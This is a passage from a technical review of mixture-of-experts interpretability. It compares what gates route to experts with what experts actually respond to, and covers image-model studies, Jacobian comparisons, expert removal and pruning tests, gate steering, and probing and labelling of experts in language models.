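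Researchers could partly solve this problem by comparing the routes of only those tokens that occur in many languages and subjects, such as the number "2012" and the comma, which appear in both an English sentence and its French translation. If the early part of the U disappeared, the early gates would be routing by token. If it remained, they would have to be detecting the language from the surrounding words.

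## What an expert responds to, compared with what it is sent

The gate determines which inputs reach an expert, but the expert then transforms them and may amplify features that had little to do with the gate's choice. An expert that receives mostly animals could respond most strongly to fur, to the outline of legs or to the grass behind them, and the record of the gate's choices would be the same in each case. Those choices may also depend mainly on earlier layers. Wang and colleagues show that, because the gates in most language models are linear, the similarity between hidden states is enough to explain the similarity in which experts they use. Separate evidence is needed to establish what the experts do with those hidden states.

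*Beyond Routing* (Tangtartharakul and Storrs, 2026) looked for such evidence in image models, using methods that neuroscientists developed to study the brain's visual areas.

### Image experts trained without class labels

Their models are convolutional networks. Three shared blocks process each image, and the gate then chooses two experts for the whole image. Each expert has two more convolutional blocks and a small readout network that produces a vector. The model's output is the gate-weighted sum of the two vectors. The researchers built models with 4, 8 and 16 experts and trained ten of each size from different random starting values.

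The researchers kept every model at about 46 million parameters by making the experts narrower as their number grew. The parameter count of a convolutional layer grows with the square of its width, so dividing an expert's width by √E, where E is the number of experts, divides its parameter count by E. An expert in the largest model has about a quarter of the capacity of one in the smallest. The researchers expected this to encourage experts to complement one another. The design is unusual because engineers normally add experts to make a model bigger.

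The models were trained by contrastive learning on 100,000 photographs from the STL10 dataset. The training program made two altered copies of each photograph by cropping, flipping, recolouring and blurring it, and the network learned to give the two copies similar outputs and different photographs dissimilar ones. Unlike most of the image models in earlier sections, these had no labels pushing them to divide images by class. The alterations also discouraged divisions by position or colour, because cropping moves the object and recolouring changes its colours, but the network has to treat the copies as the same image. The gate also averages its features over the whole picture. For both reasons, location-based experts were unlikely from the start.

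The gate often sent both copies of a photograph to the same pair of experts, although nothing required it to. The pairs matched for 79% of images with 4 experts, 58% with 8 and 45% with 16, compared with about 17%, 4% and 1% by chance. The gate was evidently responding largely to something the alterations did not change.

### Deer or grain

Tangtartharakul and Storrs began with a conventional table showing which classes went to which expert, using 8,000 test photographs in ten classes. Each expert tended to receive mostly animals or mostly vehicles. The photographs with the highest gate scores for an expert often belonged to a single class, such as trucks or birds. From this evidence alone, most people would have concluded that the experts specialised by class.

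The researchers then bypassed the gate and sent every image through every expert. For each expert, they ranked the images by the size of its response, measured as the length of its readout vector. A readout of (3, 4), for example, has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. This comes close to the clean test of functional specialisation because all the experts process the same images.

One expert looked selective for deer when the researchers ranked the STL10 test photographs by how strongly it responded to them. They repeated the ranking with THINGS, a collection of 26,107 photographs covering 1,854 kinds of object, and the same expert responded most strongly to grainy pictures full of fine detail. The deer photographs had also been grainy and finely detailed.

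Both rankings in this example used the expert's responses and differed only in the photographs, so the example doesn't compare the gate with the expert. It mainly shows the risk of using a narrow test set, which applies equally to tables of gate choices. The researchers identified the grain by looking at the top-ranked pictures. A firmer test would be to blur the deer photographs slightly and add grain to photographs of aeroplanes. If the expert responds to grain, its response should fall for the deer and rise for the aeroplanes.

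### Predicting gate scores and responses

To compare gates with experts more systematically, Tangtartharakul and Storrs used human judgements that accompany THINGS. People had picked the odd one out of three objects about 4.7 million times. Earlier researchers had reduced these choices to 66 dimensions, such as "animal-related", "metallic" and "fine-grained pattern". Each of the 1,854 objects has a value on every dimension and one photograph to represent it.

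For each expert, the researchers predicted two quantities from these values: the gate's score for the expert and the size of the expert's response. The prediction for an object has the form

prediction = b + Σ_d w_d a_d, with every w_d ≥ 0

where a_d is the object's value on dimension d, and b and the weights w_d are fitted to the data. A penalty on large weights sets many of them to zero, which leaves a shorter list of dimensions to interpret. The researchers tested each fit on objects they had left out. The measure of fit, r², is the share of the variation that the prediction explains. These are the results for a model with four experts:

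| Expert | r² for gate score | Largest weights for gate score | r² for response size | Largest weights for response size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | Furnishings, electronics, metallic | 0.14 | Electronics, black, transport |
| 1 | 0.53 | Animals, powdery or earthy, food | 0.13 | Fine-grained pattern, repetitive or spiky, animals |
| 2 | 0.54 | Furnishings, transport, electronics | 0.20 | Transport, long or thin, electronics |
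| 3 | 0.42 | Animals, food, body parts | 0.14 | Animals, body parts, flying or sky |

The mismatch is clearest in expert 1. The gate favours this expert for animals, earthy materials and food, but the expert responds most to fine, repetitive patterns. The mismatch is smaller in the other experts. For experts 2 and 3, two of the three leading dimensions are the same in the gating and in the expert's responses. Tangtartharakul and Storrs write that experts which had seemed tuned to categories turned out to prefer shapes, colours or textures, and this describes expert 1 much better than expert 3.

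The 66 dimensions explain about half of the variation in gate scores but only 13–20% of the variation in response size. So although "fine-grained pattern" is the best available label for expert 1's responses, it summarises them poorly. Some of the unexplained variation may come from the background, lighting or framing of the one photograph that represents each object. The method also rules out negative weights, so it cannot directly express that an expert responds *less* to some property. With 16 experts, the gap between the fits for gate scores and responses was smaller, with ranges of about 0.25 to 0.55 for gate scores and about 0.10 to 0.35 for responses.

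The researchers also plotted each expert's response size against its gate score for the STL10 test photographs. They found no linear relationship for any expert in any of the three model sizes, and concluded that the inputs the gate sends to an expert are not the ones the expert encodes most strongly. They give the plots without correlation coefficients, so a reader can't tell whether the relationship was absent or only weak.

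### Similar distinctions and a recurring split

An expert's response may carry information about an image that the size of the response doesn't reveal. Suppose an expert returns (5, 0) for every cat and (0, 5) for every dog. Both responses have length 5, so a ranking by size wouldn't distinguish cats from dogs, although the expert separates them perfectly.

To find distinctions of this kind, Tangtartharakul and Storrs trained simple classifiers to tell pairs of categories apart from a single expert's readout. In the four-expert model, the classifiers could separate animals from inanimate things using any expert's readout. They could also separate categories within each group, such as two kinds of animal, though less well. The pattern of easy and hard pairs was very similar across the experts, even though their top-ranked images differed. The experts' patterns were also similar for 27 broader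 categories from THINGS.

The shared blocks may explain much of this similarity. All the experts start from the same features, and a classifier can recover information that an expert merely passes along. Béna and Goodman encountered the same problem in their two-module networks. Running the same classifiers on the shared features, or on untrained experts, would show how much of the similarity comes from training the experts.

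The researchers next asked whether the same kinds of expert appear in every training run, which the 2013 experiment had not answered. Experts are not numbered consistently across models, so the researchers compared patterns of distances instead. For each expert, they measured how far apart its readouts were for every pair of the 1,854 THINGS pictures, which gave about 1.7 million distances per expert. They then calculated how closely the rankings of these distances matched between experts from all ten runs, and grouped the experts by similarity.

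In the four-expert models, the experts fitted best into two groups, out of every number tried from 2 to 15. Experts in one group responded most to animate, organic and irregularly textured things, and experts in the other to inanimate, artificial and geometric things. The same split dominated in the models with 8 and 16 experts, so it probably didn't arise merely because the gate chose two experts out of four.

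Experts can fall into two groups even though all of them separate categories in much the same way. This is probably partly because the distances depend on response size. If an expert has large responses to animals and small ones to machines, its responses to different animals will be far apart and its responses to different machines close together, but a classifier can still separate the machines.

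Ten runs for each size are good evidence that the broad split is reproducible in this design, but they don't show that a grain expert, or any other fine preference, returns each time. The split may also depend partly on the photographs. Tangtartharakul and Storrs suggest that animacy is the largest source of variation in natural images, but the ten labelled classes of STL10 are all animals (six) or vehicles (four). However, Videau and colleagues also found that the clearest division in a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet was between animals and objects, so the split is not unique to STL10. Tangtartharakul and Storrs warn that different training images, different objectives or much larger experts could give different results.

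### Does a large response mean a good match?

Much of this evidence rests on the assumption that a large response indicates what an expert is for. *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* describes a design based on the same assumption. It has no separate gate and selects the experts with the largest internal activity, on the grounds that strong activity indicates a good match between expert and input.

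An expert's largest responses might partly reflect which images were typical of its training, because contrastive training can produce longer vectors for familiar images. This training usually compares only the directions of vectors, so each correction is perpendicular to the vector it changes and therefore lengthens it. For example, a step of length 1 takes a vector of length 3 to √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16. Outputs for common kinds of image get more of these steps and grow longer. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, found that vector length tracked how familiar an image was. Networks trained on one set of small photographs gave noticeably shorter vectors for a set with different classes. This evidence applies only indirectly to *Beyond Routing*, because Draganov and colleagues measured the vectors that enter the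 loss, whereas an expert's readout passes through a weighted sum and another small network before reaching the loss.

Forcing images through an expert also means that most of the images in its ranking are ones it would not normally process. With 16 experts and two chosen per image, the gate sends an average expert only one image in eight, and training never corrected the expert's responses to the kinds of images it doesn't receive. A strong response to such an image reflects the expert's function but does not affect the model's output. Ranking the images the gate sends to the expert separately from the rest would show whether the preference for grain matters in ordinary use.

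Some language models show a closer link between gate scores and responses. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (Lo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) ran tokens through every expert in a layer, including those the gate had not selected. In Mixtral, the two selected experts usually produced the largest outputs. The tendency was weaker in DeepSeekMoE, which has 64 smaller experts per layer plus two that process every token. In Grok-1, which has eight very large experts, gate scores and output sizes did not correspond.

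Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, offer a reason to expect some link. Write x for the hidden state, rᵢ for the learned vector that gives expert i its gate score, and wᵢ for one row of the weights that the expert first applies to x. When the gate selects the expert, the gradients of the loss L are

∂L/∂rᵢ = γᵢ x  and  ∂L/∂wᵢ = δᵢ x

where γᵢ and δᵢ are single numbers. Both gradients lie along the same hidden state, so over training the gate's vector and the expert's input weights both build up from the tokens that the expert received. The optimisers that engineers use in practice alter the direction of the updates, so the two need not end up aligned.

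Ahrac and colleagues tested this on the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. Among selected experts in OLMoE, Qwen3 and a smaller version of DeepSeek-V4, higher gate scores were associated with larger responses at the expert's first step. OLMoE's selected experts also responded more strongly than its unselected experts in every layer, but in the other two models the result of this comparison depended on which of the expert's two sets of input weights the researchers measured.

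They also removed the component along the gate's vector from the selected experts' inputs, while keeping the selection of experts the same. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this increased the prediction error 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical comparison direction did. OLMoE's experts therefore use the information that the gate used to select them, whatever else they amplify.

These results may be consistent with the image study. Ahrac and colleagues measured the first step inside an expert, while Tangtartharakul and Storrs measured the end of a much deeper expert, after several layers in which other features could become dominant. In a small language model that Ahrac and colleagues trained, the link was also stronger for experts the gate had selected than for the others. Plots that include every image for every expert would tend to obscure such a link.

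### Different functions on overlapping inputs

Another way to compare experts is by how their outputs change when the input changes. An expert's Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each output number changes as each input number increases. Suppose expert A turns the input (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁, 0), and expert B turns it into (0, 3x₂). Written as lists, their Jacobians are (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 3). Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, so A and B have a similarity of 0. An expert C that returns (4x₁, 0) has a similarity of 1 with A, because its output is always twice A's.

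Liu (2026), in *Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization*, applied this measure to three layers each of Mixtral and an early Qwen mixture with 60 experts per layer. Liu averaged each expert's Jacobian over many tokens and compared the averages. Liu also measured how far the inputs of different experts overlapped. This involved weighting the hidden states by the gate's weight for an expert, finding the five directions in which they varied most, and measuring the angles θ₁ to θ₅ between two experts' sets of directions. The distance is

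d = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + θ₃² + θ₄² + θ₅²)

which is 0 for identical sets and about 3.51 for perpendicular ones.

| Model | Average similarity of Jacobians | Average distance between input directions |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.03–0.09 | 2.1–2.5 |
| Qwen | 0.00 | 2.4–2.7 |

If all five angles were equal, these distances would correspond to roughly 53 to 69 degrees. Liu concludes that the experts compute nearly unrelated functions on inputs that are distinct but partly overlapping.

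This is not a contradiction, because experts that receive the same inputs can respond to different parts of them. If experts A and B received exactly the same inputs, the distance between their input directions would be zero, whether or not they responded alike. If two copies of expert A received quite different inputs, the distance would be large, but their Jacobian similarity would be 1. In both cases, counting the gate's choices would give the wrong answer about whether the experts respond to the same things.

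Near-zero similarity is weaker evidence of specialisation than it sounds. *Meta Expert* (2026) notes that plain cosine similarities between experts fall towards zero in high dimensions. Mixtral's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so a full Jacobian has about 16.8 million entries, and two random lists of that length would typically have a similarity of around 0.0002, positive or negative. Untrained experts with random weights would therefore look unrelated too. Liu gives no baseline for untrained experts, so the result shows that the experts are not near-copies of each other, but not that training gave them different jobs. Mixtral's values are well above the random level, which suggests a small shared component. That would fit the theory that its experts began as copies of one ordinary model.

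The distance between inputs also needs a baseline. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2026) compared the separation between experts with the variation among a single expert's inputs, and found the two about equal in six language models.

Liu also trained small three-layer models to test the effect of top-k routing. With top-2 routing, the Jacobians stayed dissimilar and the average distance between inputs was 2.46. When every expert contributed to every token, some pairs of Jacobians became very similar and the distance fell to 0.48. Part of the fall in distance follows from the method, because experts that all receive every token with similar weights must have similar input directions. The change in the Jacobians is better evidence that sparse routing makes experts diverge, although the 2013 network was a soft mixture and its experts still took clearly different roles.

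Experts can even have different Jacobians and nearly identical outputs. Suppose one expert returns (10 + 0.1x₁, 10) and another returns (10, 10 + 0.1x₂). For the input (1, 1), the outputs are (10.1, 10) and (10, 10.1). Their cosine similarity is above 0.999, but the similarity of the Jacobians is zero. Both experts do contain the same large constant, (10, 10), which makes their outputs similar. Differentiation removes this constant, so the Jacobians differ because each expert depends on a different input coordinate.

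Lo and colleagues found a similar mismatch between weights and outputs. In Grok-1, the similarity between experts' weights was close to zero, but their outputs for the same token were very similar. The order of the neurons inside an expert is arbitrary, so they also rearranged the neurons to find the best match, but the similarity of the weights still reached only about 0.01. They suspect that each of Grok-1's experts is large enough to learn most of what the layer needs. DeepSeekMoE's experts also had unrelated weights, so comparing only weights would have made the two models look equally specialised. But the outputs of DeepSeekMoE's experts were mostly unrelated too.

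A layer's output can change little when the gate picks different experts, even if those experts' individual outputs are unrelated. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) estimates how many independent directions the experts' outputs cover in two language models with 64 and 128 experts per layer. The estimate never exceeds about 65% of the number of experts. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies models made by merging specialised versions of the same model, which changes many of the gates' choices. The newly selected experts' outputs were almost unrelated to those of the experts they replaced, with average similarities of 0.04 to 0.10, but the weighted sums of the selected experts' outputs before and after the change had similarities of 0.90 to 0.98. Some of that agreement comes from experts that stayed in the selection,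 but random selections with the same number of experts in common scored 0.11 to 0.15 lower.

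## What happens when the gate's choices or the experts are changed

Records of a gate's choices and the experts' responses describe only how a model normally runs. To find out what the model would do if one of its parts were different, researchers have to scramble the gate's choices, or remove or rewrite an expert, and measure how the output changes.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) note in *From Observation to Intervention* that researchers often read a transformer's attention weights as explanations of its predictions, but that experiments in 2019 showed these weights did not predict the effect of changing the corresponding inputs. Gate weights could be misleading in the same way.

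Changing the gate's choices or the experts can support three different conclusions. The gate's assignment matters if the model does worse when inputs go to other experts, and an expert matters if the model does worse without it. An expert's label is right only if removing the expert mainly harms the inputs that the label describes. For example, the label "flower expert" is wrong if removing that expert lowers accuracy on trucks as much as on flowers.

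### A removal test for location and class

In the 2013 network, silencing a location expert should cause errors in its region whatever the digit, while silencing a class expert should cause errors on its digits wherever they appear. The numbers below are hypothetical increases in the error rate, in percentage points, for both outcomes and one misleading case.

| Silenced expert (hypothetical) | 3 on the left | 3 on the right | 7 on the left | 7 on the right |
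|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer expert for the left side | 30 | 2 | 28 | 2 |
| Second-layer expert for 3s and 5s | 25 | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| First-layer expert for 3s on the left only | 58 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Silencing the expert for 3s on the left raises errors, averaged over the two digits, by 30 points on the left and 2 on the right. Silencing the true location expert gives almost the same averages, 29 and 2. Distinguishing the two experts therefore requires reporting errors for every combination of position and digit.

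Silencing an expert by setting its gate weight to zero could raise errors even if all four experts were identical. If the expert has a weight of 0.9 on digits at the left, for example, this removes most of the layer's output for those digits. Dividing the remaining weights by their sum prevents this, because identical experts would then produce the same output as before. Any new errors would have to come from differences between the experts. Changing the first layer's output can also change the second gate's choices, so a careful test would hold the second gate's weights at their original values.

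No published study appears to have run both halves of this test on one network. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) comes closest, with a removal test for class but not for position. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained image networks on ImageNet with a mixture at or near the output. They set one expert's weights to zero at a time and recorded the relative drop in accuracy, d_c, for each class c. A drop of 1 means that the network lost all its accuracy on that class. They then measured how far each expert was from being responsible for exactly one class:

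p = √[(1 − d_m)² + Σ d_c²]

Here m is the class with the largest drop, and the sum covers all other classes. The result is 0 if removing the expert destroys accuracy on one class and affects no others, 3 if it destroys accuracy on ten classes, and close to 1 if it has little effect on any class. In a mixture of 32 experts, one expert handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. The average result fell steadily as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024, so experts in larger mixtures came closer to serving a single class.

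This is good evidence that the networks depended on particular experts for particular classes. But the researchers did not rescale the remaining gate weights. When the mixture is the final layer and the gate assigns all the weight for an image to the missing expert, no class scores are left, regardless of what that expert computed. The test therefore cannot show that another expert would have done worse on the same images.

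The same paper describes how the researchers corrected a bias in a network that labelled photographs of celebrities. The network often failed to recognise blond hair on men. The researchers calculated the average gate weights for pictures of blond men and raised the "blond hair" score of any image with similar weights. Accuracy on blond men rose from 41% to 85%, while overall accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.9%. The correction uses only the gate's weights, so the result shows that those weights helped to identify pictures of blond men, but not that any expert had learned to process them.

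### Scrambling a trained gate

Riquelme and colleagues tested whether the gates in a trained V-MoE image classifier were useful by replacing one gate at a time with a random one that was equally likely to choose any pair of experts. Accuracy fell most when they randomised the gate in the second-to-last mixture layer, followed by the last. Most of the other gates could be randomised individually with little harm, although layer 9 was an exception. This result led them to try models with mixture layers only near the end, which worked well.

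A random gate changes the sizes of the weights as well as the choice of experts, and a trained network may handle weights of unfamiliar sizes badly. The researchers therefore tried shuffling the learned gate's weights among the experts, which keeps their sizes the same. Shuffling did even more harm than the random gate, so unfamiliar sizes cannot be the main problem.

When Riquelme and colleagues randomised every gate from the first mixture layer up to a chosen depth, accuracy fell quickly as they included more layers. The early experts were therefore not interchangeable, since randomising all their gates would otherwise have done little harm. Later layers can apparently make up for one wrong assignment but not for a long series of them.

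These experiments show that the assignment matters, but they do not test whether experts divide the work by position or class, as V-MoE's maps suggest, because a random gate destroys every pattern in the routing. A more specific test would exchange the gate's choices only between patches at the same position in different photographs, which would preserve any division by position and destroy other patterns. If position is what matters to an early gate, the exchange should do little harm. Exchanging choices between photographs of the same class would test the late gates in a similar way.

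### Training with a gate that never learns

Randomising a gate after training is a harsh test because the experts cannot adapt to it. They can adapt if the gate is fixed from the start of training. One example of a fixed gate is deterministic hashing, for which Tian and colleagues cite *Hash Layers for Large Sparse Models* (Roller and colleagues, 2021). DeepSeek-V4 still uses a hash rule in its first several layers.

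Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, compared learned and fixed gates in small language models with 1,024 experts per layer. Their usual gate reduces a token's hidden state to 64 numbers and selects the experts whose learned vectors are closest to it in direction. In one variant they froze the experts' vectors at random values, and in another they used a fixed rule to assign experts by position, so the experts were location-based by construction. They also trained a model with a standard linear gate and an ordinary network with the same amount of computation per token.

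| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Learned linear gate | 32.76 |
| Learned directional gate, enlarged to match the linear gate | 33.14 |
| Learned directional gate | 33.93 |
| Ordinary network without a mixture | 34.49 |
| Frozen random gate | 35.03 |
| Fixed rule based on position | 36.04 |

Ternovtsii and Bilak emphasise how little the models lost without a learned gate. Their table also suggests that learning the gate mattered, since the mixture did slightly better than an ordinary network using the same amount of computation when its gate was learned, and slightly worse with either fixed gate. However, the differences are small, and the researchers ran each fixed gate only once, whereas the learned directional gate's score of 34.22 is an average over three runs.

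The frozen gate still chose experts according to the hidden state, so similar tokens would tend to go to the same experts. The earlier layers could also learn to produce hidden states that suited the gate's random directions. The rule based on position had neither advantage and gave worse results.

Other evidence on fixed gates is mixed. The survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which random fixed gates matched or outperformed learned ones. In *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026), fixed equal weights performed worse than a learned gate on all four tasks. Equal weights are more extreme than a random gate because they treat every input alike.

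Adaptation may explain why a random gate can do so much harm when imposed after training but so little when the model trains with it. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (2026) tested this with gates that control attention instead of experts. When one attention layer of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model could adapt, the model reached a perplexity of 8.80 with either learned or random gates. When the whole model was frozen and only the gates could be trained, perplexity was 10.71 with learned gates and 42.26 with random ones. If experts behave similarly, the harm from scrambling a trained gate shows how far the experts have adapted to that gate's division, but not whether the division was the best one available.

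An interpretable division of labour may make little difference to performance. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) compares ordinary training with training that rewards the gate for sending each task to its own expert. Ordinary training produced diffuse routing, while the added reward produced a clear match between tasks and experts. Accuracy was similar, though the clearly matched experts did slightly better when there were more of them.

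### Comparing the chosen experts with alternatives

Tian and colleagues compared the experts that a gate chose for a token with equally sized sets of other experts with similar workloads. They described each expert by 128 directions that captured most of the variation in the hidden states it received, and measured how much of the token's hidden state each set's directions left unexplained. In three layers of each of six language models, the alternatives left more unexplained than the chosen experts did, by 1% to 90%, with a median of 28%.

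Some of this agreement is expected, because each expert's directions come from tokens the gate sent to it, and another token sent there is likely to resemble them. The result shows that the gate routes consistently, but not that the chosen experts improve the output.

The researchers next looked at what each additional expert contributes. They ranked the chosen experts by gate score and calculated how much of the remaining unexplained part each one accounted for:

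contribution = (unexplained before − unexplained after) / unexplained before

They did this for OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE. When they kept the higher-ranked experts the same and replaced only the later one, the chosen expert did better in all 39 comparisons. They had first compared whole sets, which seemed to suggest that the gate chooses its later experts badly, because every chosen expert after the top-ranked one contributed less than its counterparts in the alternative sets in all 39 comparisons.

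A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the top-ranked expert explains 60% of a hidden state, and the second expert explains 8 of the remaining 40 points, or 20% of the remainder. In the alternative set, the first expert explains only 30%, and the second explains 21 of the remaining 70 points, or 30%. The alternative second expert looks better, but if it came after the real top-ranked expert, it might explain only 4 of the 40 points, or 10%. Changing the whole set therefore confuses an expert's quality with how much the previous expert left unexplained.

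Tian and colleagues also tested whether gates choose experts that complement one another. If they did, a chosen expert should beat the best unchosen one by more when it follows the experts that actually precede it than when it follows a substitute group. Its lead was smaller in all 39 cases. The gates seem to choose several experts that suit a token in similar ways, rather than giving each expert a separate part of the hidden state.

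Similar inputs do not make the later experts redundant. The researchers added the chosen experts back one at a time, in order of gate score, and measured the model's next-token loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token). An additional expert clearly reduced the loss in 24 of the 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. In OLMoE's last layer, adding the second expert reduced the loss by 0.091, while adding the eighth reduced it by only 0.003. Riquelme and colleagues similarly found that a V-MoE trained to use one expert per image patch became more accurate when they let it use two or three after training.

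### Removing experts that look important

To shrink a model, engineers often delete the experts that seem least important, judging by records of their use. Engmann and colleagues tested whether such records predict the effect of removing an expert from OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They ranked experts by how often the gate selected them, the average size of their activity, the variability of that activity, and their average gate weight when selected.

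At each of 200 positions in a text, they removed the highest-ranked of the experts that the gate had selected and recorded the change in loss. They then restored that expert and did the same with the lowest-ranked one. If the ranking is informative, removing the highest-ranked expert should usually raise the loss more. They repeated this for four rankings in five layers of each model, for a total of 60 tests. None gave a reliable positive result after they corrected for the number of tests.

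As a control, they ranked the selected experts by their gate weights on the token in question instead of an average over the text. This predicted the effect of removal only in OLMoE's last layer, where the average difference was 0.23 standard deviations. If the differences followed a bell curve, removing the higher-weighted expert would do more harm about 59% of the time. One of the 60 original tests, in Qwen's last layer, showed an effect of about 0.22, but the result failed a second statistical check. The control and the usage records therefore do differ, but only narrowly.

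To measure how much a layer of OLMoE can lose, the researchers also removed the selected experts at a position in order of gate weight. In the five layers they tested among the first ten, removing seven of the eight experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083, equivalent to a perplexity increase of about 9%. In the last layer, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155 and removing seven raised it by 0.431, equivalent to perplexity increases of 17% and 54%. When almost any removal from a layer is harmless, any method of choosing which experts to delete will seem to work. Engmann and colleagues argue that this explains much of the success of existing methods.

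However, the test covers only one token at a time. Suppose two experts are equally important whenever the gate selects them, but it selects one of them ten times as often. Removing either would do the same harm to a token that uses it, but permanently deleting the more frequently used one would affect ten times as many tokens. The study shows that usage is a poor guide to how much an expert matters to a particular token, but not that usage is irrelevant to deletion.

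Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) found in *MoE Lens* that a single expert can approximate the combined output of a layer's selected experts. DeepSeekMoE normally uses six selected experts per token, plus two that process every token. Keeping only the one of the six with the highest gate weight raised perplexity by about 5% across English, French and code. They also converted the hidden state at each layer into a prediction of the next word, and the top-ranked expert usually gave about the same prediction as all six together.

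They report that the hidden states computed with one expert and with six had cosine similarities as high as 0.95 in some layers. This is less informative than the change in perplexity, because both states include the same vector from before the mixture. If that vector is large, the states will be similar whatever the experts add.

The perplexity result shows that one selected expert is nearly enough, but not that the expert with the highest gate weight is especially important. A fair comparison would keep one of the other five experts instead. In the early layers of OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues removed the seven highest-weighted experts, keeping only the lowest, and this did little harm. *MoE Lens* also did not remove experts according to a proposed role, such as French or code, so it does not test whether any such label is right.

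### Changing experts with known labels

The most direct tests of labels are in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak's companion study of the same small language models. Each expert detects one direction in the hidden state and adds a multiple of one fixed vector to that state. The researchers compared each expert's vector with the model's vocabulary to see which words it made more likely. They labelled one expert "temporal" because its vector promoted "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier".

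They then blocked particular experts so that the gate could not select them. Blocking one temporal expert reduced the probability of temporal words by 34% on relevant prompts, and blocking one geographic expert reduced the probability of geographic words by 23%. Blocking an expert for number words or one for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the gate rarely selected them for the test prompts. Removing an expert may therefore have no visible effect even if its label is correct.

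Blocking random experts had no effect, but this is a weak comparison. The gate selects only a few of the 1,024 experts in a layer, so a random expert is almost certainly inactive already. Blocking a different expert that the gate had selected for the same prompt would be a better control.

Rewriting an expert gives stronger evidence. Replacing the geographic expert's output vector lowered the probability of geographic words by 46% on relevant prompts and did not change it on control prompts. The gate could still select the expert, so the effect came from what the expert added to the hidden state, not from a change in whether the gate selected it.

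Ternovtsii and Bilak also steered the gate towards chosen experts. Steering towards a temporal expert raised the probability of temporal words on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. But steering changes the scores of every expert in the layer, so the effect does not come from one expert alone. In a separate test, temporal steering raised the probability of temporal words by 567%. Also steering towards a geographic expert in the same layer reduced the increase to 41%, while also steering towards a number expert in a different layer reduced it only to 513%.

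These experiments show that a label can correctly predict the effect of changing an expert. Part of this agreement is expected, because the labels come from the vectors that the experts add. An expert that adds a vector pointing towards place names will make those names more likely unless later layers counteract it. Only about 15% of the experts had a clear label. The models also have fewer than 100 million parameters and unusually simple experts. An expert in a large language model contains many neurons, each with its own output vector, so a list of words promoted by one vector cannot describe everything the expert does.

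## Whether an expert's role can be put into words

Three papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether the role of an expert in a large language model can be put into words. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, which a short sentence can describe. Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert serves many unrelated features, so an accurate description has to be a list. Wang and colleagues argue that the gate's routing follows the geometry of the hidden states, which nobody yet knows how to interpret in general.

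### Experts as narrow tasks

Herbst and colleagues first compared the neurons inside experts with those in dense models, which have a single feed-forward block per layer. They used k-sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from only k neurons. These are the neurons whose average activity differs most between tokens with and without the concept. If one neuron is enough, that neuron tracks the concept closely, but if the classifier needs dozens, the concept is spread over many neurons.

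They tested 12 models on 58 concepts, including verbs, LaTeX fractions and function calls in code. The score was F1, which combines precision P (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) with recall R (the share of true cases that get a "yes"):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the mixtures, one neuron often did almost as well as 64, but in the dense models one neuron did much worse. OLMoE beat a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token. Among the mixtures, Qwen3 scored higher than Mixtral, which selects a larger share of its experts. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing reduces superposition.

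However, the comparison favours mixtures. For each concept, the researchers trained a classifier on every layer of a dense model and on every expert in every layer of a mixture, then reported the best one. The reported score was therefore the best of 1,024 for OLMoE and the best of 32 for the dense model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers also tested each expert only on tokens that the gate sent to it. Of the 5,000 tokens per concept, an average OLMoE expert would receive about 625 and be tested on about 156 of them, while a dense layer would be tested on 1,250. If every classifier in both models had a true accuracy of 80% and their chance errors were independent, the best of the 32 dense classifiers would score about 82% and the best of the 1,024 expert classifiers about 90%.

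The filter can also inflate the scores by unbalancing the sample. The researchers balanced the tokens before filtering them, so an expert that receives mostly verbs might be left with a sample that is 90% verbs. A classifier that labelled every token a verb would then have an F1 of 0.95. Both effects tend to grow with more experts and sparser routing, so they could also contribute to the difference between Qwen3 and Mixtral.

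These objections are inferences from the design, and the paper does not measure how large the effects are. Some of the gap may well be real. A fairer comparison would choose the best expert on one set of tokens and score it on another, keep the classes balanced after filtering, and split each dense layer into as many groups of neurons as the mixture has experts.

The researchers then labelled whole experts. They took 32-token passages from two million tokens of the Pile and, for each expert, found the 40 with its largest single contributions, measured as gate weight times output length. A language model read 20 of these passages, along with the next tokens that the expert promoted most strongly at its peaks, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. A scorer model of the same kind then used the label to judge ten of the remaining passages and ten in which other experts in the layer were active.

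They did this for 512 experts in OLMoE and for three layers each of Qwen3 and another mixture, ERNIE-4.5. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9. The label for the bracket-closing expert scored 1.0. Another OLMoE expert completes terms from role-playing games. Its inputs are mostly common words such as "and" and "into", but it promotes words such as "raid" and "dungeon".

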